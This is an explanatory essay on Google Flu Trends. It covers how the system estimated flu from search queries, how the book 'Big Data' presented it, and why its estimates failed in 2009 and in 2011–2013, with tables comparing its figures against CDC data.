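# Google Flu Trends in Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier's "Big Data", and its later failure

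## How Google Flu Trends estimated flu from searches, 2008–2009

Google Flu Trends was a free website on which Google published estimates of current flu activity between 2008 and 2015, first for the United States and later for other countries. Google based the estimates on the words people typed into its search engine. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier (2013) open the first chapter of *Big Data* with the system, as a leading example of prediction from huge, messy data without a theory of causes. Their account is only a few paragraphs long and leaves out details of the method that determine whether the case supports their argument.

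### The problem of late figures

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks flu partly through reports from doctors. According to CDC's *Overview of Influenza Surveillance in the United States*, about 2,400 healthcare providers belonged to its reporting network in the 2008–09 season. Each week, about 1,300 sites reported how many patients they had seen and how many of those had an influenza-like illness (ILI). ILI meant a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or a sore throat, and no known cause other than flu. It did not require a laboratory test. CDC weighted the reports by state population and published the percentage of visits that involved ILI.

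That percentage is a rough measure of flu, since other infections produce the same symptoms and people who stay in bed never enter it. It also arrives late. The reporting week ran from Sunday to Saturday, sites had until Tuesday to send in their totals, and CDC published on Friday. So on the day it came out, the newest figure described a week that had ended six days before, and by the following Thursday that gap had grown to twelve days. (The timetable has outlived Google Flu Trends. CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance* gives the same Tuesday deadline and Friday release for the 2025–26 season, though most emergency departments now also send in data, often within 24 hours.)

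Nowcasting means estimating a present quantity before the official figure comes out. *Forecasting and nowcasting*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes Google Flu Trends as a way to use search data to speed up the CDC data. This is a good description, partly because it makes the dependence on the CDC clear. Google Flu Trends tried to estimate the CDC's percentages, and its estimates were judged against them.

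Researchers had already tried to detect flu faster using calls to telephone advice lines and sales of over-the-counter drugs, and one group had found that Yahoo searches containing "flu" or "influenza" tracked several years of flu data. Google worked at a larger scale and used an automatic method to choose which searches to count.

### From 50 million queries to 45

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues described the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). Five of the six authors worked at Google and one at the CDC. *Nature* published the paper online in November 2008, about a week after the site went live, and in print in February 2009.

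The team began with Google's search logs from 2003 to 2008. They took 50 million of the most common queries in the United States, on any subject, and counted how often people entered each one in each state every week. A query was an exact string of words, so "indications of flu" and "flu indications" counted as two different queries. They then divided each count by the total number of searches in the same state and week, so that growth in Google's overall traffic would not look like growth in flu.

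Next they needed a rule for turning searches into an estimate of doctors' visits. Ginsberg and colleagues used a very simple one:

logit(I) = α · logit(Q) + error

- I is the share of doctors' visits, in one region and one week, that involve ILI. This is the CDC percentage.
- Q is the query fraction: the share of all searches in the same region and week that belong to the chosen flu-related queries.
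- α is a multiplier, which the team found by fitting the formula to past data.
- The error is whatever part of logit(I) the searches do not account for.
- logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. If p is 20%, the odds are 0.2/0.8, or one to four, and the logit is about −1.39.

The model used logits because a share must lie between 0% and 100%, while a logit can take any value, so a straight line drawn through logits never produces an impossible percentage. The logit scale also seems to suit the data, since Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015) found in *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs* that the relation between individual queries and ILI was close to a straight line on this scale.

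The formula doesn't specify which searches count as flu-related, so the team tested each of the 50 million queries separately. They put each query into the formula as if it were the whole of Q and fitted the result to CDC's figures in each of the nine regions into which CDC then divided the country. They used hundreds of machines to fit the resulting 450 million models.

To score a query, they split the 128 weeks of CDC data available for each region between September 2003 and March 2007 into four parts. They fitted the formula to three parts (96 weeks) and measured how well its estimates correlated with CDC's figures in the remaining 32. A correlation of 1 means two series rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means they have no such relation. They repeated this in each region, holding out each part once, which gave 36 correlations per query.

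The team averaged these correlations after applying the Fisher Z-transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which widens the differences between high correlations. Raising r from 0.90 to 0.95 adds about 0.36 to z, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.55 adds only 0.07. Queries that tracked CDC's figures very closely therefore scored much higher than queries that tracked them fairly well.

Scoring queries across nine regions helped protect against coincidence. With 50 million candidates and only 128 weeks of data, some queries will match the flu curve in one region by luck, and far fewer will match it in all nine. But a query that follows the winter calendar nationwide can pass the test without having any connection to illness.

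"High school basketball" ranked among the top 100 queries because the basketball season and the flu season fall at the same time of year. It was left out of the final model, which used only the top 45. The team chose that number by adding up the top-scoring queries in sets of different sizes and testing each sum on weeks held back from the fitting. The top 45 gave the best match, and performance dropped steeply after the team added query 81, "oscar nominations". The team classified none of the 45 as unrelated to flu, but 19 of the next 55 as unrelated, and those 19 accounted for more than half of the search volume for the 55.

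Ginsberg and colleagues did not filter out irrelevant queries at the start, although doing so would have saved a great deal of computing. They explained that filtering might have discarded something useful, and that an unfiltered list let them check the method. If the highest-scoring queries had looked entirely unrelated to flu, that would have been evidence against the whole approach. They therefore used no medical knowledge to select the queries, but did use some when they reviewed the results.

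Google kept the 45 queries secret. Lyn Finelli, who headed flu surveillance at CDC, said in CIDRAP News' *Google uses search data to estimate US flu activity* (2008) that people who knew the terms might change how they searched, which would make the estimates worse. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, later gave a few examples, including "symptoms of flu", "symptoms of bronchitis" and the misspelling "pnumonia". Only 14% of the original model's queries contained the word "flu", and these supplied 2% of its search volume. Nearly half of the volume came from searches about complications of flu, such as pneumonia and bronchitis, and their symptoms. Much of the signal therefore came from searches about things that tend to accompany flu but that people can also look up for other reasons.

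### One model for the whole country

After choosing the 45 queries, the team added up their shares in each region to get Q. They then fitted the formula again to all nine regions together, using 128 weeks of data from each, or 1,152 data points in total. This gave a single value of α for the entire United States. The same model could then produce an estimate for any region or state from the searches made there, with a delay of about one day.

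All the computing went into choosing the queries, and the final model had just one input and one multiplier. The 45 queries had no individual weights, so a popular query counted for more than a rare one only because more people entered it. Lampos and colleagues, two of whom worked on Google's Flu Trends team, later pointed out that a single stray query could therefore distort the total.

The CDC supplied no figures for weeks outside the annual flu season, so the team left those weeks out when fitting the model. The model still produced estimates for them, but the team described these as unvalidated.

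### How well it matched CDC's figures

On the data used for fitting, the model's estimates had a mean correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's percentages, with regional values from 0.80 to 0.96. A more demanding test used 42 later weeks per region, from March 2007 to May 2008, which the team had kept out of every earlier step. In that test, the mean correlation was 0.97 and the lowest regional value was 0.92. The team also compared its estimates for Utah with figures the state had collected and found a correlation of 0.90.

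During the 2007–08 season, Ginsberg and colleagues also ran preliminary versions of the model live and sent the results to CDC every week. In early February the estimates for the mid-Atlantic region (New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania) showed a sharp rise. On 3 March they indicated that flu there had peaked in the eighth week of the year. CDC's data later confirmed both the rise and the peak. Across the regions, the estimates were consistently available one to two weeks before CDC's reports.

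These are strong results, but a correlation measures whether two curves move together, not whether they sit at the same height. Estimates that were exactly twice the true figure every week would have a perfect correlation of 1. Cook and colleagues therefore added a second measure, of the size of the errors, when they assessed the system. The 42 held-out weeks also cover only the tail of one flu season and the whole of the next, which is little evidence of how the model would perform in unusual years. Cook and colleagues took the good match in those weeks as a sign that the model was not overfitting, meaning that it had not just fitted accidental patterns in past data. The errors of later years cast doubt on that interpretation.

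Google's search logs for the project went back only to 2003, and more years of data would have helped. According to Google's post *How we help track flu trends* (2008), the unusually severe 2003–04 season made it possible to find a more reliable set of search terms.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, α is 0.8 and 1% of all searches in a region this week are flu-related.

1. The odds for the searches are 0.01/0.99, and the logit is about −4.60.
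2. Multiplying by 0.8 gives about −3.68.
3. Turning that logit back into a percentage gives an estimate of about 2.5% of doctors' visits.

Now suppose a frightening news story prompts healthy people to look up symptoms and remedies. The query fraction doubles to 2%, though nobody else has fallen ill. The logit of 2% is about −3.89, multiplying by 0.8 gives −3.11, and the estimate becomes about 4.3%.

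CDC set the national baseline for the 2007–08 season, the level above which flu activity counts as elevated, at 2.2% of visits, and the season's peak was 5.9%. The estimate for the invented region has therefore risen from just above the baseline to more than halfway towards that peak, with no more illness than before. A real outbreak that doubled the same searches would have produced the same 4.3%, because the formula cannot distinguish searches by people who are sick from searches by people who are only worried.

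The percentages in the example are simplified because they leave out an intercept, a constant added to the right-hand side of the formula. *Nature* printed the formula without one, but the copy of the paper that Google posted on its own site includes it, as does the restatement by Lampos and colleagues. An intercept would shift both estimates up or down, but it would not change the proportional effect of the scare on the odds of an ILI visit. With α at 0.8, doubling the searches would still raise those odds by roughly 75%.

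### Limits the authors stated

Ginsberg and colleagues anticipated this problem. In a pandemic, they wrote, "panic and concern among healthy individuals" could cause a surge in the query fraction and exaggerate the estimates. They were not certain this would happen, and thought it equally possible that people who were ill would keep using the same searches as before, in which case the system would work as intended. They also warned that less dramatic events could cause false alerts, such as a recall of a popular cold remedy, which would lead many healthy people to search for its name. CIDRAP News reported another concern from the draft that Google posted at the launch, which was that media coverage of Flu Trends might itself change how people searched.

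The authors wrote that they had not designed the system to replace laboratory diagnosis or traditional surveillance such as the CDC's network. Searches cannot identify the virus behind an outbreak, and they lack the demographic information, such as patients' ages, that doctors' reports often include. The authors considered the estimates most useful for prompting further investigation and the collection of direct measures of disease.

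Finelli told CIDRAP News that CDC staff would check the site daily or several times a week, discuss any unusual signal with Google, and then alert the state and local health departments concerned.

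## What "Big Data" claimed for Google Flu Trends

CDC staff meant to use Google's estimates as a prompt for further checks. Mayer-Schönberger, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Cukier, data editor of *The Economist*, gave the system a much larger role in *Big Data*. They used flu searches as the first piece of evidence for their argument that people would increasingly learn about the world from enormous collections of data, often without knowing why the patterns in them hold.

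### The three shifts

The argument rests on three changes in how people handle data, and Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier devote a chapter to each. They also summarised the changes in an essay adapted from the book, which *Foreign Affairs* published in spring 2013.

The first change is from samples to all the data, or N = all. In *The Rise of Big Data*, Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger wrote that people should no longer "settle for small amounts or samples". They accept that sampling works for simple questions. A random sample of 1,100 people can answer a yes-or-no question to within 3 percentage points, 19 times out of 20, whether the population is 100,000 or 100 million. Samples are less accurate for subgroups, a problem that complete data remove. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of people asked, so if only 100 of the 1,100 belong to the group of interest, the margin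 for that group is about 10 points.

In "Big Data", "all" means all the data on a given subject, which need not be a large amount. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier give the example of a study of match-fixing in sumo wrestling, whose data on more than 64,000 bouts over eleven years took up less space than a digital photo. They add that collecting everything is sometimes impossible or unnecessary, and that statistics remain useful.

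The second change is from exact data to messy data. Their best evidence comes from two Microsoft researchers, Michele Banko and Eric Brill, who gave four language-processing algorithms more and more text to learn from. A simple algorithm that did worst with half a million words did best with a billion, and its accuracy rose from 75% to more than 95%. Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger conclude that a lot of imperfect data can work better than a little clean data, "provided the data set is not completely incorrect".

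The book gives a stricter condition in a parenthesis. It says that hundreds of cheap thermometers in a vineyard can give a better picture than one good one, as long as they introduce no systematic bias. Suppose, for example, that each of 400 thermometers is typically wrong by 2 degrees, some too high and some too low. Their average will typically be wrong by only 0.1 degrees. But if every thermometer also reads 1 degree too warm, the average will be about 1 degree too warm, however many thermometers are added. This condition matters a good deal for flu searches, because a frightening news story pushes many people's searches in the same direction at once.

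The third change is from causation to correlation. "Big data helps answer what, not why, and often that's good enough," Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger write. They say knowing the causes is desirable, but argue that causes are hard to find and that people often see them where none exist. One of their examples is the delivery company UPS, which replaces vehicle parts when sensors pick up heat or vibration patterns that preceded earlier breakdowns, and can look for the underlying fault later.

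Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier are less careful elsewhere. In the essay, they say that the causes people think they have found are "many times" an illusion. In the first chapter of the book, they call the whole ideal of identifying causal mechanisms an illusion, and add that big data overturn it. A reader could take either the modest claim or the sweeping one to be their view.

Their example of a cancer treatment also blurs the distinction between a cause and the mechanism behind it. If aspirin and orange juice put a deadly disease into remission, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the book, the biological mechanism matters less than drinking the potion. That is reasonable only if the potion causes the remission. If healthier patients just happen to drink more orange juice, drinking it will help nobody. For estimating flu, a correlation is enough for as long as it lasts,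 because nobody is trying to cure flu by changing what people search for.

### How the authors used the flu example

Chapter 1 opens with the H1N1 virus, or swine flu, in 2009. There was no vaccine, so health officials could only try to slow the virus down, and for that they needed to know where it already was. The CDC's figures were one or two weeks old, but Google's engineers had just published a method for tracking flu almost in real time. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier conclude that in the 2009 crisis Google's system was "a more useful and timely indicator" than government statistics. They also promise that the world will have a better tool for predicting the next pandemic, and so for preventing its spread.

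Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier at first put "predict" in quotes, which suits a system that estimated current flu activity, but then drop the quotation marks. The publisher's description of the book goes further, with the question "how did Google searches predict the spread of the H1N1 flu outbreak?"

The chapter also misdescribes the method. It says that Google tested 450 million models by comparing their predictions with the CDC's figures for 2007 and 2008. Google's team actually scored those models on data that ended in March 2007, and kept the following 42 weeks aside to test the finished model. The error makes the most convincing test of the system look much weaker, because a good match in the weeks used to choose a model proves very little. The book also omits the original paper's warning that panic among healthy people could inflate the estimates.

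Later in chapter 1, Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier use the flu example again to argue that the size of a dataset matters. They write that Google could measure flu almost as well as the official data could, and that Farecast, a service that forecast air fares, could tell travellers when to buy. They claim that both could do this well only by analysing hundreds of billions of data points. Yet by their own account, an early version of Farecast produced worthwhile savings in simulations with 12,000 price records. They don't compare Google's flu results with results from a smaller set of searches, so the example cannot show how much the size of the dataset contributed.

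In chapter 2, Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier use Google Flu Trends to illustrate N = all. They write that using billions of searches instead of a small random sample refines the analysis enough to predict the spread of flu in a single city. But "all" here means all Google searches, not all cases of flu. The search data leave out people who were ill but didn't search, and include people who searched but weren't ill. The figures that the model had to match also came from a sample, of about 1,300 reporting sites a week.

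The *Foreign Affairs* essay makes the clearest use of the case for the other two shifts. Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger say that the sheer size of the search data more than made up for its misspellings and incomplete phrases. They then note that someone might have entered a flu-related search because they were ill, had heard a colleague sneeze, or were worried by a news report. The system, they write, "doesn't know, and it doesn't care". This describes the formula accurately, but the formula works only while the mix of reasons stays roughly constant. Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger acknowledge in the same passage that media reports can affect searches, and that Google may have overestimated flu the previous December.

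### What happened in the 2009 pandemic

The claim about 2009 is the easiest to check, because Cook and colleagues had already compared Google's estimates with CDC's figures for that year. They split the pandemic into a first wave, from the end of March to the start of August, and a larger second wave, from August to December. They also compared Google's original model, launched in 2008, with the revised model that replaced it on 24 September 2009, in the middle of the second wave.

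The table gives each model's correlation with the CDC's national figures and its root mean square error, in percentage points of doctors' visits. This error is the square root of the average of the squared weekly misses, so large misses count for more.

| Period | Original model: correlation | Original model: error | Revised model: correlation | Revised model: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic, from September 2003 | 0.906 | 0.6 | 0.942 | 0.5 |
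| First wave, March–August 2009 | 0.290 | 0.8 | 0.945 | 0.1 |
| Second wave, August–December 2009 | 0.916 | 2.3 | 0.985 | 0.7 |

In the first wave, the original model's estimates hardly followed the CDC's figures. The correlation was 0.29, which means that a straight-line relation with the estimates accounts for about 8% of the week-to-week variation in the CDC's figures. Cook and colleagues excluded the weeks of 27 April and 3 May from this calculation because of the tremendous media attention, although those were among the weeks when officials most needed to know where the virus was.

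In the second wave, the original model's estimates followed the shape of the CDC's figures and peaked in the same week, but its error was nearly four times as large as before the pandemic. Over both waves, it underestimated the share of doctors' visits for flu-like illness by an average of 1.4 percentage points. This is a big gap, since the threshold for elevated flu activity in the 2007–08 season was 2.2%. The model underestimated flu activity in every region of the country.

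Google's team had worried about the opposite error, that frightened people would search too much. Searches that named the illness did rise early in the pandemic, but they made up only about 1% of the original model's volume. The model relied far more on searches about complications such as pneumonia, and people made fewer of these than expected from the CDC's figures. The query "symptoms of flu" still tracked those figures closely, but it could do little to offset the others because the formula added all the searches together.

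Cook and colleagues were unsure why searches had changed. Perhaps the new virus led people to look up complications less often, or perhaps people with flu search differently in spring and summer. The CDC's figures may also have shifted, since there was some evidence that people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks. The query "swine flu" was popular in 2009, but it could not have helped the model because it had not tracked flu in earlier seasons and so would not have been selected.

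The revised model had about 160 queries, four times as many as the original, and they were much more directly about flu. Searches for flu symptoms made up 69% of its volume, up from 8% in the original, while searches for complications and their symptoms fell from 48% to 17%. Its queries were also rarer, so it used only a quarter of the original's search volume, but it was more accurate in every period. This complicates the book's lesson about size, because although Google needed enormous logs to count rare queries reliably, the improvement came from better-chosen searches and newer CDC data.

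The revised model's excellent result for the first wave does not show how well it would have performed at the time, because Google had fitted it to CDC's figures for 29 March to 13 September 2009, which included that wave. The second wave was a fairer test, as most of it came after the fitting period, and the model did very well there. Even so, the mix of searches behind the model was changing. Searches for specific symptoms, such as fever, fell from 39% of its search volume before the pandemic to 28% in the first wave and 20% in the second.

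The system was certainly faster than the official statistics, but it was not always more useful. In the spring, when the virus was new, its estimates were close to useless as a guide to the CDC's figures. They were accurate in the autumn, but only after Google had corrected the system with several months of those same government statistics. In their opening account, Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier mention neither the failure in the spring nor the revision.

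Some critics have overstated the case in the other direction. The statistician Kaiser Fung quotes the book's claim in *Google Flu Trends' Failure Shows Good Data > Big Data* (The Conference Board, 2014) and replies that the system "completely missed" the pandemic. An analysis in *Science* that year uses the same phrase. The phrase is fair for the original model in the first wave but wrong for the pandemic as a whole, since even that model identified the week of the October peak. Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and CDC, are too favourable in concluding that both models "performed well" during the pandemic, because they rely heavily on correlation and give too little weight to the size of the errors.

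### The claim about cities

At launch, the service offered no estimates for areas smaller than a state. The developers wrote only that the system "may be capable" of covering large cities, according to CIDRAP News. They had fitted the formula to regional figures, so a city estimate assumed that searches and doctors' visits were related in the same way there.

To support the stronger claim in chapter 2, Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier cite in a note *Google flu trends* (2012), by Dugas, Hsieh and colleagues. *Google flu trends* compared Google's city-level estimates with confirmed flu cases and measures of crowding in one inner-city emergency department. HCPLive's *Google Search Trends Successfully Predict High Flu Volume in Hospitals* reported that the department was at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore and that the comparison ran from January 2009 to October 2010. Google's estimates rose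 and fell with the number of positive flu tests and with the number of adults and children who arrived with flu-like symptoms. For children, the estimates also tracked how busy the department was and how many patients left without being seen.

This supports the idea that searches carry local information, and the positive tests make it better evidence than a match with symptoms alone. But it comes from one hospital over less than two years, much of it during a single pandemic. In *Google Flu Trends Spatial Variability Validated Against Emergency Department Influenza-Related Visits* (2016), Klembczyk, Jalalpour and colleagues, including Dugas, described the earlier validation work as limited to "isolated clinical locations".

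When Google introduced the revised model in September 2009, it recalculated its estimates for earlier years. If Dugas and colleagues used the recalculated figures, their estimates for the spring of 2009 came from a model that Google had already fitted to data from that spring. The study would then show only that the estimates matched local flu in hindsight, not that they could predict its spread to a city. The study also did not compare Google's full set of searches with a random sample of them, so it cannot show that using all the data made the difference.

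### What the authors could have known

The acknowledgements in *Big Data* are dated August 2012. The errors that made Google Flu Trends notorious became public the following winter, so it would be unfair to blame Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier for missing them.

The trouble in 2009, however, was already documented. Cook and colleagues had published their study a year earlier in a free-to-read journal, and the abstract includes the correlation of 0.29. It also includes the reassuring conclusion, which may be all that a hurried reader noticed. A few months before that study, Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011) had pointed out in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* that rates of flu-like illness do not necessarily follow rates of infection with the flu virus. This bears directly on the book's statement that Google could measure the prevalence of flu.

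In their acknowledgements, Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier thank two people who knew the subject well: Jeremy Ginsberg, the first author of Google's original paper, and David Lazer, who later led the 2014 analysis in *Science*. This does not show that either of them read the passages on flu.

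## The overestimates of 2011–2013 and the diagnosis in Science

In February 2013, six months after the date on the acknowledgements in *Big Data*, the journalist Declan Butler reported in *Nature* that Google Flu Trends had badly overestimated that winter's flu. Winstein (2013), in *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity*, had already charted data up to 26 January and found Google's estimate 6.3 percentage points above the CDC's for the week ending 19 January. Butler's report put the error in the headlines.

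Butler reported that Google's figure was almost double the CDC's, though later accounts usually say Butler found it to be more than double. Both ratios are right, because they compare different weeks. The table shows the percentage of doctors' visits that involved ILI, using figures from *Google Disease Trends*, a 2013 paper by Copeland, Romano and colleagues at Google.

| Week beginning | CDC | Google Flu Trends | Difference (points) |
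|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 1.83 |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 3.97 |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 5.78 |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 6.04 |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 5.19 |

The CDC's figure peaked in Christmas week and then dropped, while Google's went on rising for three more weeks. Google's peak was therefore about 1.7 times the CDC's peak, but 2.3 times the CDC's figure for the same week. (Winstein's gap of 6.3 points is for the same week as the 6.04 in the table. The CDC's figure presumably rose a little as late reports came in.)

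### Ten seasons in three places

*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) checked the system over a much longer period, from June 2003 to March 2013. It compared Google's weekly estimates with CDC figures for the whole country and the mid-Atlantic states, and with emergency department records for New York City.

For each series, they estimated a baseline, the level of ILI expected at that time of year without a flu epidemic, and counted everything above it as excess. In the 2012–13 season, Google's excess was 2.68 times the CDC's nationally and 2.08 times the CDC's in the mid-Atlantic states. In New York City, it was 2.96 times the excess in the hospital records. By Google's estimates, this was easily the worst flu season in more than a decade, whereas the CDC rated it "moderately severe". Google's national figures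 also crossed the epidemic threshold eight weeks too early.

Yet Google's estimates correlated closely with the official figures that season. A linear fit between the two accounted for 90% of the weekly variation nationally and 94% in New York City, where the overestimate was greatest. Olson and colleagues concluded that correlation, the measure Google's own studies had relied on most, was inadequate for judging the estimates. They recommended checking how well the estimates matched the timing of an epidemic's start and peak, and its total size.

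They also wrote that New York's emergency department data arrived about a day late, the same delay as Google's. Three of the five authors worked for the city health department that ran this system, so they had some stake in the comparison. Still, if they are right about the delay, Google's main advantage over the CDC did not exist in New York.

### How long the estimates had been too high

The overestimates had started a year and a half before Butler's report. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy, King and Vespignani, 2014), published in *Science*, found that Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013.

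That count covers two flu seasons with errors of very different sizes. Google's estimate overshot the CDC's level by more than 50% in 2011–12 and reached more than double the CDC's level in 2012–13.

Few people noticed the overestimates in the first season, 2011–12, because there was so little flu. In the week beginning 1 January 2012, the CDC reported 1.74% and Google estimated 2.86%. Copeland and colleagues counted this as an error of 1.13 points, the largest before the 2012–13 season, and thought the model had performed "quite well" up to that season. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues objected in a follow-up paper, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014), that errors measured in points look small whenever flu is low. As a share of the CDC's figure, the error that week was about 65%.

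The errors also followed patterns. If Google's estimate was too high one week, it was likely to be too high the next, and the size of the error varied with the time of year. Because the errors weren't random, someone who kept comparing Google's estimates with the CDC's reports could have corrected much of the error.

### First diagnosis: big data hubris

Lazer and colleagues gave two explanations. The first was what they called "big data hubris", the often unstated assumption that big data can replace traditional data collection and analysis rather than supplement them.

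Lazer and colleagues argued that picking the best matches for 1,152 data points from 50 million candidate queries invited overfitting. Those data points were also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Flu tends to rise in all nine regions every winter, so Google's team was in effect matching queries to four flu seasons. Lazer and colleagues described the original system as "part flu detector, part winter detector". They thought Google's team should have recognized the problem from the high score of "high school basketball", although that query did not make the final 45.

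This explains very well why the original model missed the spring wave of 2009, when flu spread outside the winter season. It less obviously explains the overestimates of 2011–2013, because by then Google was using the revised model, which used more queries and focused more closely on flu symptoms.

The best evidence that the problem persisted comes from Lampos and colleagues, who had access to Google's search data. They rebuilt the original method, refitted it before each season and measured how much each query contributed to the estimates. From December 2011 to April 2012, when the rebuilt model's estimates were far too high, the most influential query was "rsv", or respiratory syncytial virus, a different infection that also circulates in winter. It supplied 24.5% of the signal, followed by "flu symptoms" with 17.5% and "benzonatate", a cough medicine, with 6.2%.

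The rebuilt model was not the one Google was running, so this does not prove what went wrong on the live site, but it is consistent with the 2011–12 season. Flu was mild and came late that season, and the CDC's national figures did not cross Olson and colleagues' epidemic threshold until the eighth week of 2012. A system that partly measured winter rather than flu would still have reported the usual winter illness.

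The same explanation fits 2012–13 poorly. A winter detector should estimate an ordinary flu season, not the worst in a decade. The rebuilt model, which was fitted more recently, was also off by only 9.5% on average that season, while the live model was failing. So the two overestimates may well have had different main causes.

Lazer and colleagues also used "hubris" to mean that Google's engineers had left recent CDC reports out of the model. Stefansen, one of those engineers, confirmed in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (2014) that the system had used CDC data only for its initial training. Stefansen also repeated Google's earlier statement that the system was never meant to replace traditional surveillance. That is a fair defence of what Google said about the service, but it doesn't explain why a model built to match the CDC's reports didn't use them once they were published.

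### Second diagnosis: algorithm dynamics

The other explanation is algorithm dynamics, which means that the data a service produces are altered when engineers change the service or the public changes how it uses it. Google changed its search engine constantly, and its official search blog listed 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone. Lazer and colleagues singled out two earlier changes. Google announced in June 2011 that it would show related searches, and in February 2012 that it would respond to symptom searches with a list of possible conditions.

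In *Improving health searches, because your health matters*, Google's announcement of the second change, Zeiger (2012) said that people who search for a symptom often go on to search for a related condition. Google added the list to make this easier. If someone with a cold searches for "cough and fever" and clicks on flu in the list, Google may record a flu search that the person would never have typed. Such searches raise the query fraction, and therefore the estimate, without any new cases of flu. Google had fitted the model to searches made before September 2009, when these lists did not yet exist.

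Lazer and colleagues looked for signs of this using Google Correlate, a public tool that listed the searches whose popularity rose and fell with a given series of numbers. They found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the errors in Google's estimates. Those are the kinds of searches they would expect the new suggestions to encourage.

This evidence is indirect, because outsiders could not check whether the searches that grew were ones the model counted. Google never published the 45 queries in the original model or the full list in the revised one. Google Correlate worked only at the national level, and it did not return any of the example queries Google had released. Lazer and colleagues suspected that those examples were misleading and that Google had disguised the real queries. "They get an F on replication," Lazer said of Google's team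 in Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*.

Google had a reason for secrecy. When the service launched in 2008, the *New York Times* printed a query that the model actually used, and according to Copeland and colleagues, searches for it increased immediately.

*Organizing lists of related searches* (Provine, 2011), which announced the first change, gives examples such as Greek philosophers, Van Gogh's paintings and the casts of films. It does not mention flu or health, so the change's effect on flu searches is an inference. The second change did concern health, but it came in February 2012, when the estimates had been running high for months. It cannot have caused the 65% error in the first week of January, but it could have contributed to the larger errors a year later.

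A healthy person who has been reading alarming news might also look up flu treatments, or how to tell flu from a cold. Google's explanation would therefore also account for the searches that Lazer and colleagues found.

### Google's explanation: worried searchers

Google's team attributed the overestimates to heavy news coverage of a severe flu season, which they thought had led worried people to search for flu. Several researchers had suggested the same explanation to Butler. In *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches*, Weiss (2013) reported that, according to Stefansen, Americans had searched for flu more in early 2013 than at any earlier time.

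To guard against this, the system checked whether the latest count for each query was within the expected range, and removed queries that had jumped suddenly. But the engineers had designed this check for ordinary news spikes, which mostly last three to seven days. Copeland and colleagues wrote that the surge in the winter of 2012–13 lasted the whole season and the check did not catch it. The timing of the worst errors fits their account. New York State declared a public health emergency over flu on 12 January, and Google's estimate peaked in the week that began the next day, well after the CDC's had fallen.

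Lazer and colleagues replied that the media explanation could not account for 2011–12, when the proportional errors were already large. They also criticised the chart that Google offered as evidence. It supposedly compared news coverage with errors from 2004 onwards, but the news data seemed to start only in 2010. That left out the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu scare of 2009, during which, they said, the 2009 model had performed relatively well.

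The point about earlier scares is weaker than it looks, because Google fitted the 2009 model to data up to September of that year, which included the bird flu scare and the first months of swine flu. Any query that surged with the news in those periods would have matched the CDC's figures poorly and been less likely to be selected. Only the autumn of 2009 tested the model on a scare outside that data.

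Copeland and colleagues also reported what other models would have estimated for the week of 13 January 2013, when the CDC's figure was 4.52% and the live system's was 10.56%. Refitting the existing model to data from 2003 to 2012 lowered the estimate to 8.21%. Elastic net, which gives each query its own weight and discards many of them, lowered it to 5.82%, removing more than three quarters of the error. Google's team made this comparison after the failure, so the alternatives might have done worse in live use. Worry about flu probably did increase searches that winter, but the alternatives used searches from the same winter and produced smaller errors. The distortion therefore depended on the model too, and Google had left the live model unchanged for more than three years.

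### What the CDC's old reports could do

Whatever the cause, Lazer and colleagues argued that Google could have avoided most of the damage. They tested this by comparing Google's estimates with a lagged CDC model, a simple forecast of current flu from CDC figures that are already some weeks old. In their follow-up paper they wrote it as

flu(t) = a + b₁·flu(t−2) + b₂·flu(t−3) + b₃·flu(t−4) + s(t)

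Here flu(t) is the CDC's percentage in week t, s(t) is an adjustment for the week of the year, and fitting the formula to past data supplies the other numbers. It contains no information from the latest two weeks and no searches at all. The combined model adds Google's estimate, g:

flu(t) = a + b₁·g(t) + b₂·flu(t−2) + b₃·[g(t−2) − flu(t−2)] + b₄·[g(t−3) − flu(t−3)] + s(t)

The terms in square brackets are Google's errors two and three weeks earlier. If Google's estimates have recently been 3 points too high, the model can use that to lower this week's estimate.

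In the *Science* comparison, the average weekly error (mean absolute error) was 0.486 percentage points for Google Flu Trends, 0.311 for the lagged CDC model and 0.232 for the two combined. All the differences were statistically significant. The lagged CDC model's error was 36% smaller than Google's, and even CDC data three weeks old gave better estimates than Google Flu Trends. This is a very poor result for a system meant to improve on late CDC figures.

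But adding Google's estimates to the lagged model cut its remaining error by 25%. So the searches contained information about the current week that the old reports lacked, and a model could extract it once it accounted for Google's recent errors.

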